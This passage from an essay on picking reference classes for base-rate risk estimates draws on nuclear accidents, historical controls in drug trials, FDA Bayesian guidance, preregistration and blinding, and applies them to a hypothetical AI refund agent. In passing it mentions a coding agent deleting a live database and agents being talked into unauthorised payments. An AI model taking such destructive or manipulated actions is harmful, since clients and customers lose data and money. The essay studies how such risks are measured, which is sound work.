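| American power reactors, full-scale accidents only | 1 | 3,600 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Only the newest generation of designs | 0 | 40 | Unknown |

The partial meltdowns were at Fermi 1 in Michigan, Chapelcross in Scotland, Lucens in Switzerland and Saint-Laurent in France, which had two. Including them doubles the rate. They belong in an estimate of how often fuel melts, but much less clearly in an estimate of how often a modern plant contaminates a region, because some involved only a small part of the fuel.

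At least four early experimental or military reactors in Canada and the United States also suffered partial meltdowns. An analyst who counts these accidents also has to count all the years in which such reactors ran safely. Adding only the meltdowns to the ten would give a rate of about 1 in 1,000, which would be wrong because the 14,500 years cover only power reactors.

The counts differ by a factor of about three, and every count that includes an accident gives a rate well above the 1975 estimate. It is less certain that they refute the estimate. At 1 in 20,000, the world's reactors should have had about 0.7 core melts by 2011. The probability of five would have been about 0.1%, but that figure treats the melts as independent, and three of them happened at Fukushima because of one tsunami. The probability of three separate accidents would have been about 4%. A defender of the estimate could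 also count only American reactors, because Rasmussen's team had studied two American plants before any of the accidents happened. At the 1975 rate, the probability of an accident in 3,600 reactor-years would be about 16%. The American accident rate is thus as high as the world's, but the American record is too short to prove the study wrong.

The nuclear industry objects to all these counts mainly because the reactors that failed are unlike the ones it builds now. Chernobyl had no full containment building, and its reactor could become more powerful as its cooling water boiled away. Operators at Three Mile Island misread their instruments, and American plants overhauled their training afterwards. The Fukushima plant dated from the 1970s and stood behind a sea wall far too low for the tsunami. These points are all true and relevant to the risk of a new reactor.

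Critics reply that after every accident somebody found a reason to exclude it. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), the sociologist John Downer identified four arguments that experts used to protect the credibility of reactor risk estimates: the estimates had not really failed, one plant's failure had no bearing on the rest, the people at fault had broken the rules, or engineers had since corrected the mistakes. If an analyst accepts such an argument every time, no accident can raise the estimated rate, because the analyst has removed each one from the reference class.

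One way to test these exclusions is to remove a design's safe years from the table along with its accidents. Dropping Chernobyl's design, the strongest of the industry's exclusions, makes little difference. The design had run for only about 400 reactor-years, so the rate changes from 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 3,500. Dropping every older design removes all the accidents, but also nearly all the operating experience. By March 2011 the newest generation consisted of four Japanese reactors with about 40 years of operation between them, and that many years without a meltdown cannot rule out a meltdown rate of 7% a year.

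The case for modern designs therefore rests on engineering calculations like Rasmussen's. The American manufacturer Westinghouse puts the chance of core damage in its AP1000 reactor at about 5 in 10 million per year. Confirming that would take some 6 million reactor-years without core damage, so the calculation may be right, but the operating record can't support it. The record since Fukushima also doesn't settle whether the industry has learned. The world's reactors have run for about 6,000 more reactor-years without a meltdown, but there would be a 29% chance of that even at the old rate of one accident in 4,800 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting found little or no effect of learning, depending on which list of accidents they used.

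The refund agent's managers could argue, as the industry did, that the six incidents among money-moving agents shouldn't count because they came from older models. But then they must also exclude the older models' deployments that had no incidents. If that leaves no deployments, they have no evidence from that class and can't conclude that its incident rate is zero.

### Patients from earlier trials

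A trial of a new drug normally assigns patients at random to the drug or to a control group, which receives the standard treatment. Using patients from earlier trials as controls saves time and lets more of the new patients get the drug. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock set six conditions for doing this. *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (Harton, Segal and colleagues, 2021) quotes all six. The table pairs each condition with its nearest equivalent for the refund agent.

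| Pocock's condition | Equivalent for the refund agent | Records that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier patients had the same, precisely defined standard treatment | The same model, tools and powers | None |
| They were in a recent study with the same entry requirements | Recent deployments at clients chosen in the same way | Perhaps the company's own releases |
| Doctors judged the results by the same methods | The same definition of a serious incident and the same effort to find one | Perhaps the company's own releases |
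| Their important characteristics were similarly distributed | Similar shops, customers and sums of money | Perhaps the chatbots |
| The same organisation ran the study, with largely the same investigators | The same company and engineers | The company's own releases |
| Nothing else suggests that results will differ | No known reason to expect a different incident rate | None |

Pocock's conditions are strict even for medicine. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) write in *Summarising salient information on historical controls* that earlier patients only occasionally meet them exactly. They would pool old and new controls without adjustment only if both came from essentially the same study. Harton and colleagues wanted to use ordinary health records, which fail the fifth condition by definition and may fail the third. Depending on the source, these records may capture as few as 30%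 of deaths.

The company needs more from old records for its refund agent than Pocock did for a drug trial. He wanted information about the standard treatment, which stays the same from one trial to the next, and he still expected the new trial to have a randomised control group. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* stresses that he meant his conditions for combining old controls with that group, although drug reviewers sometimes cite them more widely. The company has nothing equivalent to an unchanged treatment. It wants to learn about the new system from records of systems that worked differently, which is closer to predicting a new drug's side effects from those of other drugs.

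The best evidence of how badly historical controls can mislead comes from six treatments that researchers also tested in randomised trials. *Randomized versus historical controls for clinical trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) reports that the new treatment did better in 44 of 56 trials with historical controls (79%), but in only 10 of 50 randomised trials (20%). Treated patients fared about the same in both kinds of trial, so the gap came mostly from the historical controls, who had done worse than the randomised ones. Some of the randomised trials were probably too small to detect a real benefit, but that would not explain why the controls differed.

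*A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* (Ghadessi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) lists several reasons why earlier patients might do worse than patients in a new trial. Standard care improves, and researchers may admit healthier patients to a trial than doctors see in ordinary practice. More sensitive tests also move milder cases into each stage of a disease, so patients with the same diagnosis seem to live longer than before.

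Adjusting for known differences barely changed the results that Sacks and colleagues examined. The likely reason, according to *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* (1978), is that using historical controls almost assumes that doctors already know every factor that determines how patients respond, when they keep discovering new ones. Harton and colleagues' method weights each outside patient by how closely he or she resembles the patients in the trial, but it can correct only for recorded characteristics. Using it for the refund agent would also require past deployments that closely resemble the new one, and there are none.

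A trend of this kind would bias an AI company's figures in opposite directions, depending on how the company uses its old record. Suppose clients have become better at supervising agents. If the company compares its new agent with the old money-moving agents, the comparison will make the new one look safer than it is, as historical controls did for new drugs. But if it uses the old record as a prior for the new agent, it will overestimate the risk. The company therefore has to say how it is using the old record before it can call that record cautious.

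Doctors still found uses for old cases. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (Peto, Pike and others, 1976) says that historical controls may be enough if a treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. It says old records are most valuable for casting doubt on new claims. If a drug seems to work only because the randomised controls did much worse than such patients usually do, the result is probably a fluke. The refund agent's company could apply the same check if it sent complaints at random to the agent or to human staff. If the agent did better only because the staff had made far more errors than in previous years, the company should distrust the result.

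Regulators have also accepted historical controls when the alternative was no trial at all. Ghadessi and colleagues describe Carbaglu, a drug for a disorder affecting fewer than ten Americans at a time, which won approval in 2010 based on medical charts and a historical comparison. International guidance reserves this approach for exceptional cases, in which the treatment's effect is dramatic, the usual course of the disease is highly predictable and doctors can measure the outcome objectively. Regulators can face strong pressure to go further. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved eteplirsen, for a fatal muscle disease in boys, after a study comparing 12 patients with 13 from two registries, although the agency's advisers had voted against approval.

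### The FDA's draft rules for priors

In January 2026, the FDA published a draft of *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which sets out how drug companies should build a prior from earlier data. The FDA allowed 60 days for comments, and *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing*, a statistics paper from October 2026, still cites the document as a draft. The draft is not binding, and even a final version would contain recommendations rather than legal requirements. But a company that ignores the recommendations risks having its trial rejected.

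The FDA wants a company to start from all the relevant evidence, including any that casts doubt on the drug. The company should write down its standards for including a study before it begins a systematic search. It should then describe each source it used or left out, give its reasons, and explain what it did to avoid choosing studies for their favourable results. The FDA's tests of relevance resemble Pocock's conditions: similar patients, treatments and outcomes, the same methods of measurement, recent data, and no important change in care since. Relevance is a matter of degree, so a company can use a less relevant study if it gives that study less weight.

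Under these rules, the refund agent's managers could still choose the chatbots as their reference class, but they would have to report the record of the agents that move money and justify leaving it out of the estimate. An insurer who read the report could see how many other records the company had looked at.

The company should put the complete prior in the trial's protocol, with a justification, and send it to the FDA early enough for comments before the trial starts. This stops anyone from adjusting the prior to fit the new results, but it does not stop a company from choosing old studies because of what they found. The FDA partly addresses this by noting that it can help to decide how to borrow from earlier trials while still blinded to their results. That is possible when the earlier trials are still running, as they might be if a company plans a study in children while its adult trials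 continue. It does not help anyone choosing among well-known AI incidents, because the results have already been read.

The third concern is what the FDA calls prior-data conflict, in which the new results would be surprising if the prior were right. The company should simulate such conflicts before the trial, including the case where the drug has no effect, and afterwards report how far the prior and the data disagreed. It should also show what the conclusion would have been with other reasonable priors. The FDA describes several ways to reduce a prior's influence when new data contradict it, including the mixture priors discussed earlier, but does not require any particular one.

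If a company gave adult results full weight in a children's drug trial, those results would often meet the usual standard of proof before any child had taken the drug, and could outweigh whatever the trial found. The same problem arises with the refund agent. If the chatbots' record had full weight, the estimate from a pilot of 30 deployments would exceed the 5% limit only if at least 18 of them had serious incidents. At one tenth of the weight, as shown earlier, three would be enough. A reviewer who asked for this threshold in advance would see that the pilot could hardly fail at full weight.

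The FDA also gives a simple test of exchangeability. Cases are not exchangeable if knowing only their outcomes would help someone guess which case each outcome belongs to. The FDA's example is a cancer drug aimed at a particular molecule. Anyone told that the drug worked well in one group of patients and badly in another would guess that the first group's tumours had the molecule.

By this test, the chatbots and the money-moving agents are probably not exchangeable. Most people told that one group had a rate of 1% and the other 10% would guess that the agents had the higher rate. That undermines the partial pooling described earlier, which treated the classes' rates as draws from one distribution. The FDA suggests including the known difference in the model and treating only the remaining variation as exchangeable. For the refund agent, that means estimating the effect of being able to move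 money, but only one of the three classes had that ability.

### How much of this could work for AI

The range safety officer could count nearly 2,900 rocket flights because people noticed successful launches as well as failures, and nuclear analysts know how long every power reactor has run. Drug companies can often obtain the records of individual patients from earlier trials. For AI agents, only developers and their clients have comparable records, and they rarely publish them. A company could apply the FDA's rules to its own deployments now, but not properly to its competitors'. Companies or regulators could disclose the missing records.

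There is also less agreement about how to define outcomes for AI incidents than in medicine. Doctors can disagree about whether a tumour has shrunk, but they have published standards for deciding. If an earlier trial defined or analysed its outcome differently, the FDA says a company can consider reanalysing the old data, but warns that the records needed may be missing and that reanalysis can introduce bias. A company comparing serious incidents among AI agents would often find only a news report or a client's complaint, which may not contain enough detail to reclassify the event.

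The pace of change is the hardest obstacle. Pocock could ask for a recent study of the same treatment because standard treatments last for years, but by the time an AI agent has a long record, its developer has usually replaced the model. However, a developer that has kept the old model can run it and the new one on identical complaints, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point. The comparison is then current rather than historical, with no difference in customers or methods of measurement. Like the simulations described earlier, this works for common errors but not for very rare incidents.

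AI companies can also collect new data faster and more cheaply than drug companies. A firm can release an agent to 30 shops, have human staff handle a random share of the complaints, and stop within minutes if something goes wrong. A mistaken prior then does limited damage, provided that the firm revises it as new data come in and that a shop can survive the harm. Nuclear engineers could not learn the meltdown rate from a cautious trial.

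The FDA can enforce its rules because it reads the plan before the results exist and can refuse to approve the drug. NASA's managers had no comparable outside check. They claimed the risk of an engine failure was 1 in 100,000, and the engineers who put it at about 1 in 300 reported to them. Similarly, no regulator has to accept a company's prior before the company releases a refund agent. An insurer or a large client could demand to see the list of reference classes and the reasons for excluding any of them, and could decline to do business with the company if it refused.

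## Procedures that limit convenient choices

The company, its insurer and its clients can agree on procedures that make it harder to pick a convenient reference class, even if no regulator requires them. Researchers have tried most of these procedures on their own work, where they are tempted to find a publishable result rather than a low risk estimate.

### Fixing the class before seeing the rates

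Preregistration means writing down an analysis, with a date that others can verify, before seeing the data. For a base rate, the document must specify the reference class, the definition of an incident and the unit of exposure. Leaving any of these open can change the decision. Suppose the company commits to the money-moving agents as its reference class but doesn't define "serious". Their six incidents give an estimate of 10.7%. If the company later decides that four of the six losses were too small to count, the estimate falls to 4.1% and meets the 5% limit.

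Many researchers who preregister do not follow their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 psychology studies against their preregistered plans. In two studies, the researchers had followed the plan fully, and in one they had disclosed every deviation. In the other 24, they had not fully disclosed at least one deviation. In 12 studies, they had changed the rules for excluding data without fully disclosing the change. Exclusion rules are the nearest equivalent to a reference class because they determine which cases count.

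Results are similar in other fields. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the articles it checked had no undisclosed deviations. In medicine, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) estimated that the main outcome differed from the registered one in 29% to 37% of studies, though it was often unclear whether the researchers had disclosed the change.

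Some deviations are harmless or unavoidable. One team in the psychology sample mistakenly recruited 81 children instead of 80. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, replaced the AI model its plan had named for extracting data and dropped two variables because its final data set did not contain them.

Evidence is mixed on whether preregistration makes research more honest. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, and found no lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test results from economics experiments. Economists can register a study with very little detail, and only 44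 of the 83 preregistered articles had an analysis plan. Registration alone made no visible difference to p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until its result is statistically significant), but studies with a plan showed less of it. Careful researchers may be more likely to write plans, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link might not hold if journals made plans compulsory.

A company that registers a plan to use "similar deployments" has committed to almost nothing, because both the chatbots and the money-moving agents fit that description. Somebody also has to compare the result with the plan. In one trial, medical journals sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, but this did not change the number of discrepancies.

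*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that researchers treat their plans as adjustable, and that an adjustable plan cannot guarantee a test's error rate. This is correct, but a dated plan still lets a reader see what changed. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a paper on AI agents' memory, shows how to report such changes. Each analysis was fixed in a document before the data existed, and a table in the paper lists every analysis and every recorded deviation. The paper also reports that one plan had a plus sign and a minus sign swapped.

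If the company changes its reference class, it should print the planned estimate next to the new one and explain why it switched. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) points out that researchers may report an unplanned estimate only because it came out large, or because the planned one failed.

A company can still evade these procedures by writing several plans and revealing only the one that gave the result it wanted, or by looking at the rates privately before writing the plan. A public registry makes it harder to hide the other plans, but it can't show whether someone had already seen the rates.

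### When the incidents are already famous

Anyone choosing a reference class for AI agents has probably heard about the coding agent that deleted a live database. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that preregistration can still help when the data already exist. This applies to famous incidents because people usually know about the failures but not the number of deployments, so an analyst can fix the class and definitions before asking any developer for that number. The same preregistration can cover unopened records, such as clients' complaint logs, and can bind the company for its next product.

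The analyst should also list the incidents they already knew about and calculate the estimate without them. Suppose two of the six incidents among the money-moving agents were in the news and led the critic to think of that class. Leaving out those two deployments gives 4 incidents in 58 and an estimate of 7.6%. That figure is too low, because the two incidents did happen, but it is still above 5%, so the case against release would not depend on the publicity.

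### Choosing without seeing the rates

Physicists often hide the answer from themselves while they decide how to analyse an experiment. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the practice in particle physics began with Luis Alvarez, who noticed that a group claiming to have found free quarks was correcting its data and choosing which experimental runs to accept. He suggested that they do this blind, and the group never published another result on free quarks.

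*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes two common methods of blinding an analysis. Physicists can develop the whole analysis on simulated data, or the software can add a secret number to the final result until the analysis is finished. The physicists must agree beforehand to accept whatever result appears when they remove the blind.

Blinding lets the analyst fix a bad plan without knowing which way the change will move the answer, which is an advantage over preregistration. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, a psychology experiment, the analyst found an inconsistency in the registered plan and corrected it while still blind to the real data. The best direct comparison of the two methods is *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, in which 61 teams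 preregistered their analyses of a dataset and 59 worked on an altered version of it first. The blinded teams deviated from their plans less often, and the two methods took about the same time.

For the refund agent, a colleague could describe each group of deployments, including its size, to the person choosing the class but leave out the incident counts. This would work well for the five industries in the earlier example, because few people could guess whether hotels or phone companies had the lower rate. It would not work well for the main dispute, because most people could guess which class has the higher rate, and a manager who wants a low figure could choose the chatbots without seeing the counts. The person choosing should therefore also have no stake in the answer, since blinding only prevents them from picking a class because its count happens to be favorable.

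### Letting opponents draw up the list

If nobody neutral is available, the managers and the critic can agree on a list of classes before either sees the rates. Scientists who disagree sometimes design a study together in this way, and call it adversarial collaboration. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most had found the work harder than usual but thought the result was better, and several valued having to justify choices that the other side considered arbitrary. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories. The survey included nobody whose collaboration had collapsed, so it probably makes the method look easier than it is.

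People who agree on a procedure may still disagree about the probability. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. For the refund agent, a more realistic aim than agreement on the probability is a list that neither side can later call rigged.

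Either side should be able to add a reference class by giving a written reason, and neither should be able to veto one. A company could defeat the purpose by choosing a weak opponent, or one that shares its interests. A client that hopes to cut staff costs may want the agent released as much as the managers do, while the shop's customers are not represented. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a cheaper substitute, a "red team" of colleagues who play devil's advocate. A red team is better than no opponent, but its members work for the same company as the managers.

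### Who pays for the estimate

The strongest evidence about incentives comes from factory inspections in Gujarat, India, where polluting plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of the 473 plants in their study, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team repeat some measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

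Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the limit. For one air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports by 80%, and the plants also polluted less. The experiment made all its changes at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements contributed most to the improvement.

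Drug trials provide a closer parallel to choosing a convenient class. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that drug companies tend to test their products against weaker competitors. Even against the same competitor, a psychiatric drug looked 49% more effective when its maker had funded the trial. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, and in one of the three others. Most of the gap came from unfavourable trials going unpublished. It shrank after leading medical journals began to require preregistration in 2005, although other standards were changing at the same time.

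An insurer loses money if it underestimates the refund agent's risk, but competition weakens its incentive to avoid that mistake. Suppose three insurers offer to cover a loss of $1 million, each using a different reference class, and their break-even premiums per deployment are about $11,000, $38,000 and $107,000. The company buys the cheapest policy, so the insurer with the most convenient class wins the business and discovers its mistake only when the claims arrive. A regulator may instead lean towards the highest rate, because the public will blame it for a disaster it allowed but may never notice a useful product it delayed.

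Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop discussed insurers as a possible model for independent AI risk assessment. The experts also concluded that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it, and the paper lists random assignment of evaluators as a research topic. For base rates, AI companies could pay into a common fund, which would assign an analyst to each new product and have a second analyst repeat the count for one estimate in five.

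### Showing every defensible class

An analyst can publish the estimate from each reference class instead of choosing one. Sara Steegen and three colleagues proposed this for data analysis in 2016 and called it multiverse analysis. The researcher lists the reasonable options at each step, runs every combination and reports all the results. In 2020, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues described the specification curve, a chart that sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks which options produced each one.

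The 120 teams in the religion project together carried out something close to a multiverse analysis, since each chose its own method. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and colleagues report that all but three teams found that religious people had higher well-being. Only 65% found that this depended on how normal religion was in a person's country. The first result holds under almost any team's method, while the second depends on which method is chosen.

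For the refund agent, the analyst can combine the three records in seven ways and start from either of two common priors:

| Records used | Starting from Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Starting from Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and own releases | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Chatbots | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| All three | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Chatbots and money-moving agents | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Own releases | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| Money-moving agents and own releases | 8.9% | 9.5% |
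| Money-moving agents | 10.7% | 11.3% |

Nine of the 14 estimates are below 5%, but the pattern is more useful than the count. Every estimate that includes the chatbots is low enough to allow release, and every estimate that includes the money-moving agents without the chatbots is too high. The starting prior matters only when the reference class is the company's own releases.

Either side can pad the list by splitting a category into smaller groups. If the managers divide the chatbots into ten groups of 40, with one incident in each of four groups, they add 20 estimates, all below 5%, and the share of estimates that permit release rises from 64% to 85%. If the critic instead divides the money-moving agents into ten groups of six, the share falls to 26%, because a group that small gives an estimate above 5% even with no incidents.

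The share of estimates on one side of a limit is therefore not a probability, and the analyst should not report it as one. Padding misleads readers much less if they look at which choices separate the high estimates from the low ones, because splitting the chatbots does not change that pattern. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* recommends that organisers register in advance how they will handle and report the separate results, which stops them from choosing a flattering summary afterwards.

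### Testing the rule on earlier deployments

The managers' rule is to use systems that did the same job, and the critic's is to use systems that could do the same damage. Both rules also apply to other products, so an analyst can test them on past deployments. For each deployment, the analyst applies each rule using only the records that existed at the time, writes down the resulting probability, and then looks up what happened. This prevents anyone from defending a class with an argument that would have failed in earlier cases.

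The difficulty is the number of cases. Suppose one rule gives 1% for every deployment and the other gives 10%, and one of them is right. The analyst could favour the 10% rule if there are at least three serious incidents and the 1% rule otherwise. Keeping the chance of a wrong verdict below 5% either way takes 61 deployments. Rules that are closer together need many more:

| Rates the two rules give | Deployments needed |
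|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 61 |
| 5% and 10% | about 290 |
| 2.2% and 3.8% | about 1,200 |

Only deployments for which the rules give different classes count towards these totals. If the rules give the same class four times out of five, the first test needs about 305 deployments in all. It also assumes the deployments fail independently.

None of the company's twelve earlier releases had an incident. If rules are scored on this record, the one that gives the lowest probabilities always scores best, even if it is a poor rule. Twelve releases without an incident are only about three times as likely at an incident rate of 1% as at 10%, so the managers could not fairly present a good score on this record as a successful test.

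An industry-wide record might be long enough, but Jackson and colleagues note that sources differ widely in how they report damage, which makes it hard to check a risk model against past incidents. The analyst could instead score the rules on something more common, such as mistaken refunds of any size. That would need fewer deployments, but it assumes that a rule which predicts small mistakes also predicts large ones. Someone other than the analyst should keep part of the record sealed until both sides have fixed their rules, whichever outcome is used. Otherwise a manager could adjust a rule to fit the past cases and then present that fit as a test of the rule.

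### Saying in advance what would count against the class

An analyst who uses the chatbots as the reference class should say before release what evidence would make them abandon that choice. A suitable rule for the refund agent is to drop the chatbots if there are two or more serious incidents in the first 30 deployments. This will happen about 5% of the time if the chatbots are the right comparison, and about 78% of the time if the money-moving agents are.

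The rule matters because ordinary updating changes the estimate slowly. After two incidents in 30 deployments, the estimate based on the chatbots is still only 1.5%, and the company would carry on. Under the rule, it would switch to the money-moving agents as its reference class, get an estimate of 9.3% and stop.

The company need not wait for serious incidents before reviewing its risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest listing a model's assumptions, with the evidence for each, and reviewing the model when something undermines one of them. Here, the chatbots are a good comparison only if the refund agent's ability to make payments adds little risk. If a professional tester talks the agent into a large payment, or customers start sharing a trick that works, that is evidence against the assumption even if the bank stops every transfer.

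The exact threshold can be somewhat arbitrary. For *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, scholars on opposite sides of a dispute worked with an impartial referee, and one side registered 20% support for restrictions as the level it would consider a problem. The paper acknowledges that 20% is somewhat arbitrary, but nobody could change it after seeing the survey results.

People can agree to a test and still avoid accepting its result. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* discusses a project in which supporters of rival theories agreed on experiments meant to rule out some of the theories. It warns that such projects may fail because scientists normally revise a theory when new evidence goes against it. The company could likewise call its second incident minor, or say that engineers have fixed the cause. It should name the person who will decide whether an incident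 counts, preferably someone at the insurer or a client, and agree that a later repair does not remove an incident from the total.

Physicists have a rule against changing an analysis after seeing the answer, except when leaving it alone would make them look stupid, for example if all the signs of dark matter appeared at midnight on the first Saturday of the month. The refund agent's company needs a similar exception for real blunders, such as counting a loss that turns out to have happened at a different firm. When it uses the exception, it should publish the estimate with and without the change.

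### A protocol for the refund agent

These procedures can be combined in the following order:

1. The company defines a serious incident as a loss above a stated sum to a client or its customers within a year of release, and chooses the deployment as its unit. It records the number of payments as well.
2. The managers and the critic each propose classes, with a written reason for each. They agree on a minimum size and on how to treat incidents they already know about.
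3. They register the list, the starting prior, the 5% limit and the conditions for abandoning a class.
4. An analyst whom neither side pays directly collects the incident counts and the number of deployments, and a second analyst recounts a sample.
5. The company publishes every estimate, including those that forbid release, and lists any changes to the plan.
6. The report identifies the assumption on which the decision depends and the evidence that would test it.

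The main estimates, and what a person has to believe in order to rely on each, are:

| Class | Estimate | Decision | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: chatbots that cannot pay | 1.1% | Release | The power to move money adds little risk |
| C: the company's own releases | 3.8% | Release | The same engineers and tests make the new agent about as safe as products that could not pay |
| All of them pooled | 2.2% | Release | The new agent resembles a mixture that is 85% chatbots |
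| B: others' agents that move money | 10.7% | Do not release | The power to move money matters more than the job |

Reporting that three of the four classes permit release would be misleading, because the pooled record is barely independent of the others, and the company's own record no longer permits release if the analyst starts from Beta(1, 1). The analyst should report that the decision depends on whether the power to move money matters, and that the incident counts alone cannot settle this.

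Other evidence could help decide which reference class to use, and the easiest to get is in the reports on the six incidents among the money-moving agents. Those agents did other work, such as settling invoices. If all six losses came from misread invoices, that class is a poor guide to an agent that never handles invoices, but it is a good guide if the agents paid people who had simply asked for money.

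The chatbots' clients may have better evidence. An employee had to approve each refund that a chatbot recommended, and some clients will have kept records of the refunds that employees refused. Suppose these refusals prevented a serious loss at 30 deployments that had no other incident. If the chatbots had been able to pay refunds themselves, there would have been 34 incidents in 400 deployments, and the estimate would be 8.6%. If the refusals prevented a serious loss at only two such deployments, the estimate would be 1.6%. These figures would measure the effect of letting chatbots pay, so no one would have to argue about which class is more similar.

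The most direct test is to run the refund agent itself at 61 shops, with an employee approving every payment. The employee should decide on each refund before seeing the agent's decision, to avoid simply approving its mistakes. The company then counts the shops where the agent would have caused a serious loss. If the company gave the chatbots and the money-moving agents equal weight beforehand, two such shops would put the estimate at 3.3% and three would put it at 6.2%. It can therefore commit to releasing the agent if there are two or fewer.

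The registered plan also needs to include the weights, because a critic who gave the chatbots only a 20% chance of being the right comparison would still be at 5.2% after two. The trial is better at distinguishing the two classes than at enforcing the limit, since an agent with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass about 41% of the time. Dishonest customers also may not try very hard until they learn that the agent can pay them without asking anyone.

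### Reading somebody else's base rate

Most people who meet a base rate had no part in choosing the class. They can ask:

- **What counts as an incident?** Check who decided the doubtful cases, and whether near misses are in or out.
- **What is the denominator?** It should cover the same systems, places and dates as the incidents.
- **When did the analyst choose the class?** A dated plan is good evidence only if it is specific enough to exclude the alternatives.
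- **What other classes were available, and what were their rates?** If the analyst gives only one, assume that it may be the most favourable.
- **Who paid for the estimate?** Ask what the analyst would have lost if the figure had come out on the other side of the limit.
- **How many incidents is it based on?** A single incident among the company's twelve releases would have raised that estimate from 3.8% to 11.5%.
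- **What does the class leave out?** Look for a feature of the new system that none of the old ones had, such as the power to pay.
- **What would make the analyst abandon the class?** If no result would, new incidents are unlikely to change the estimate much.
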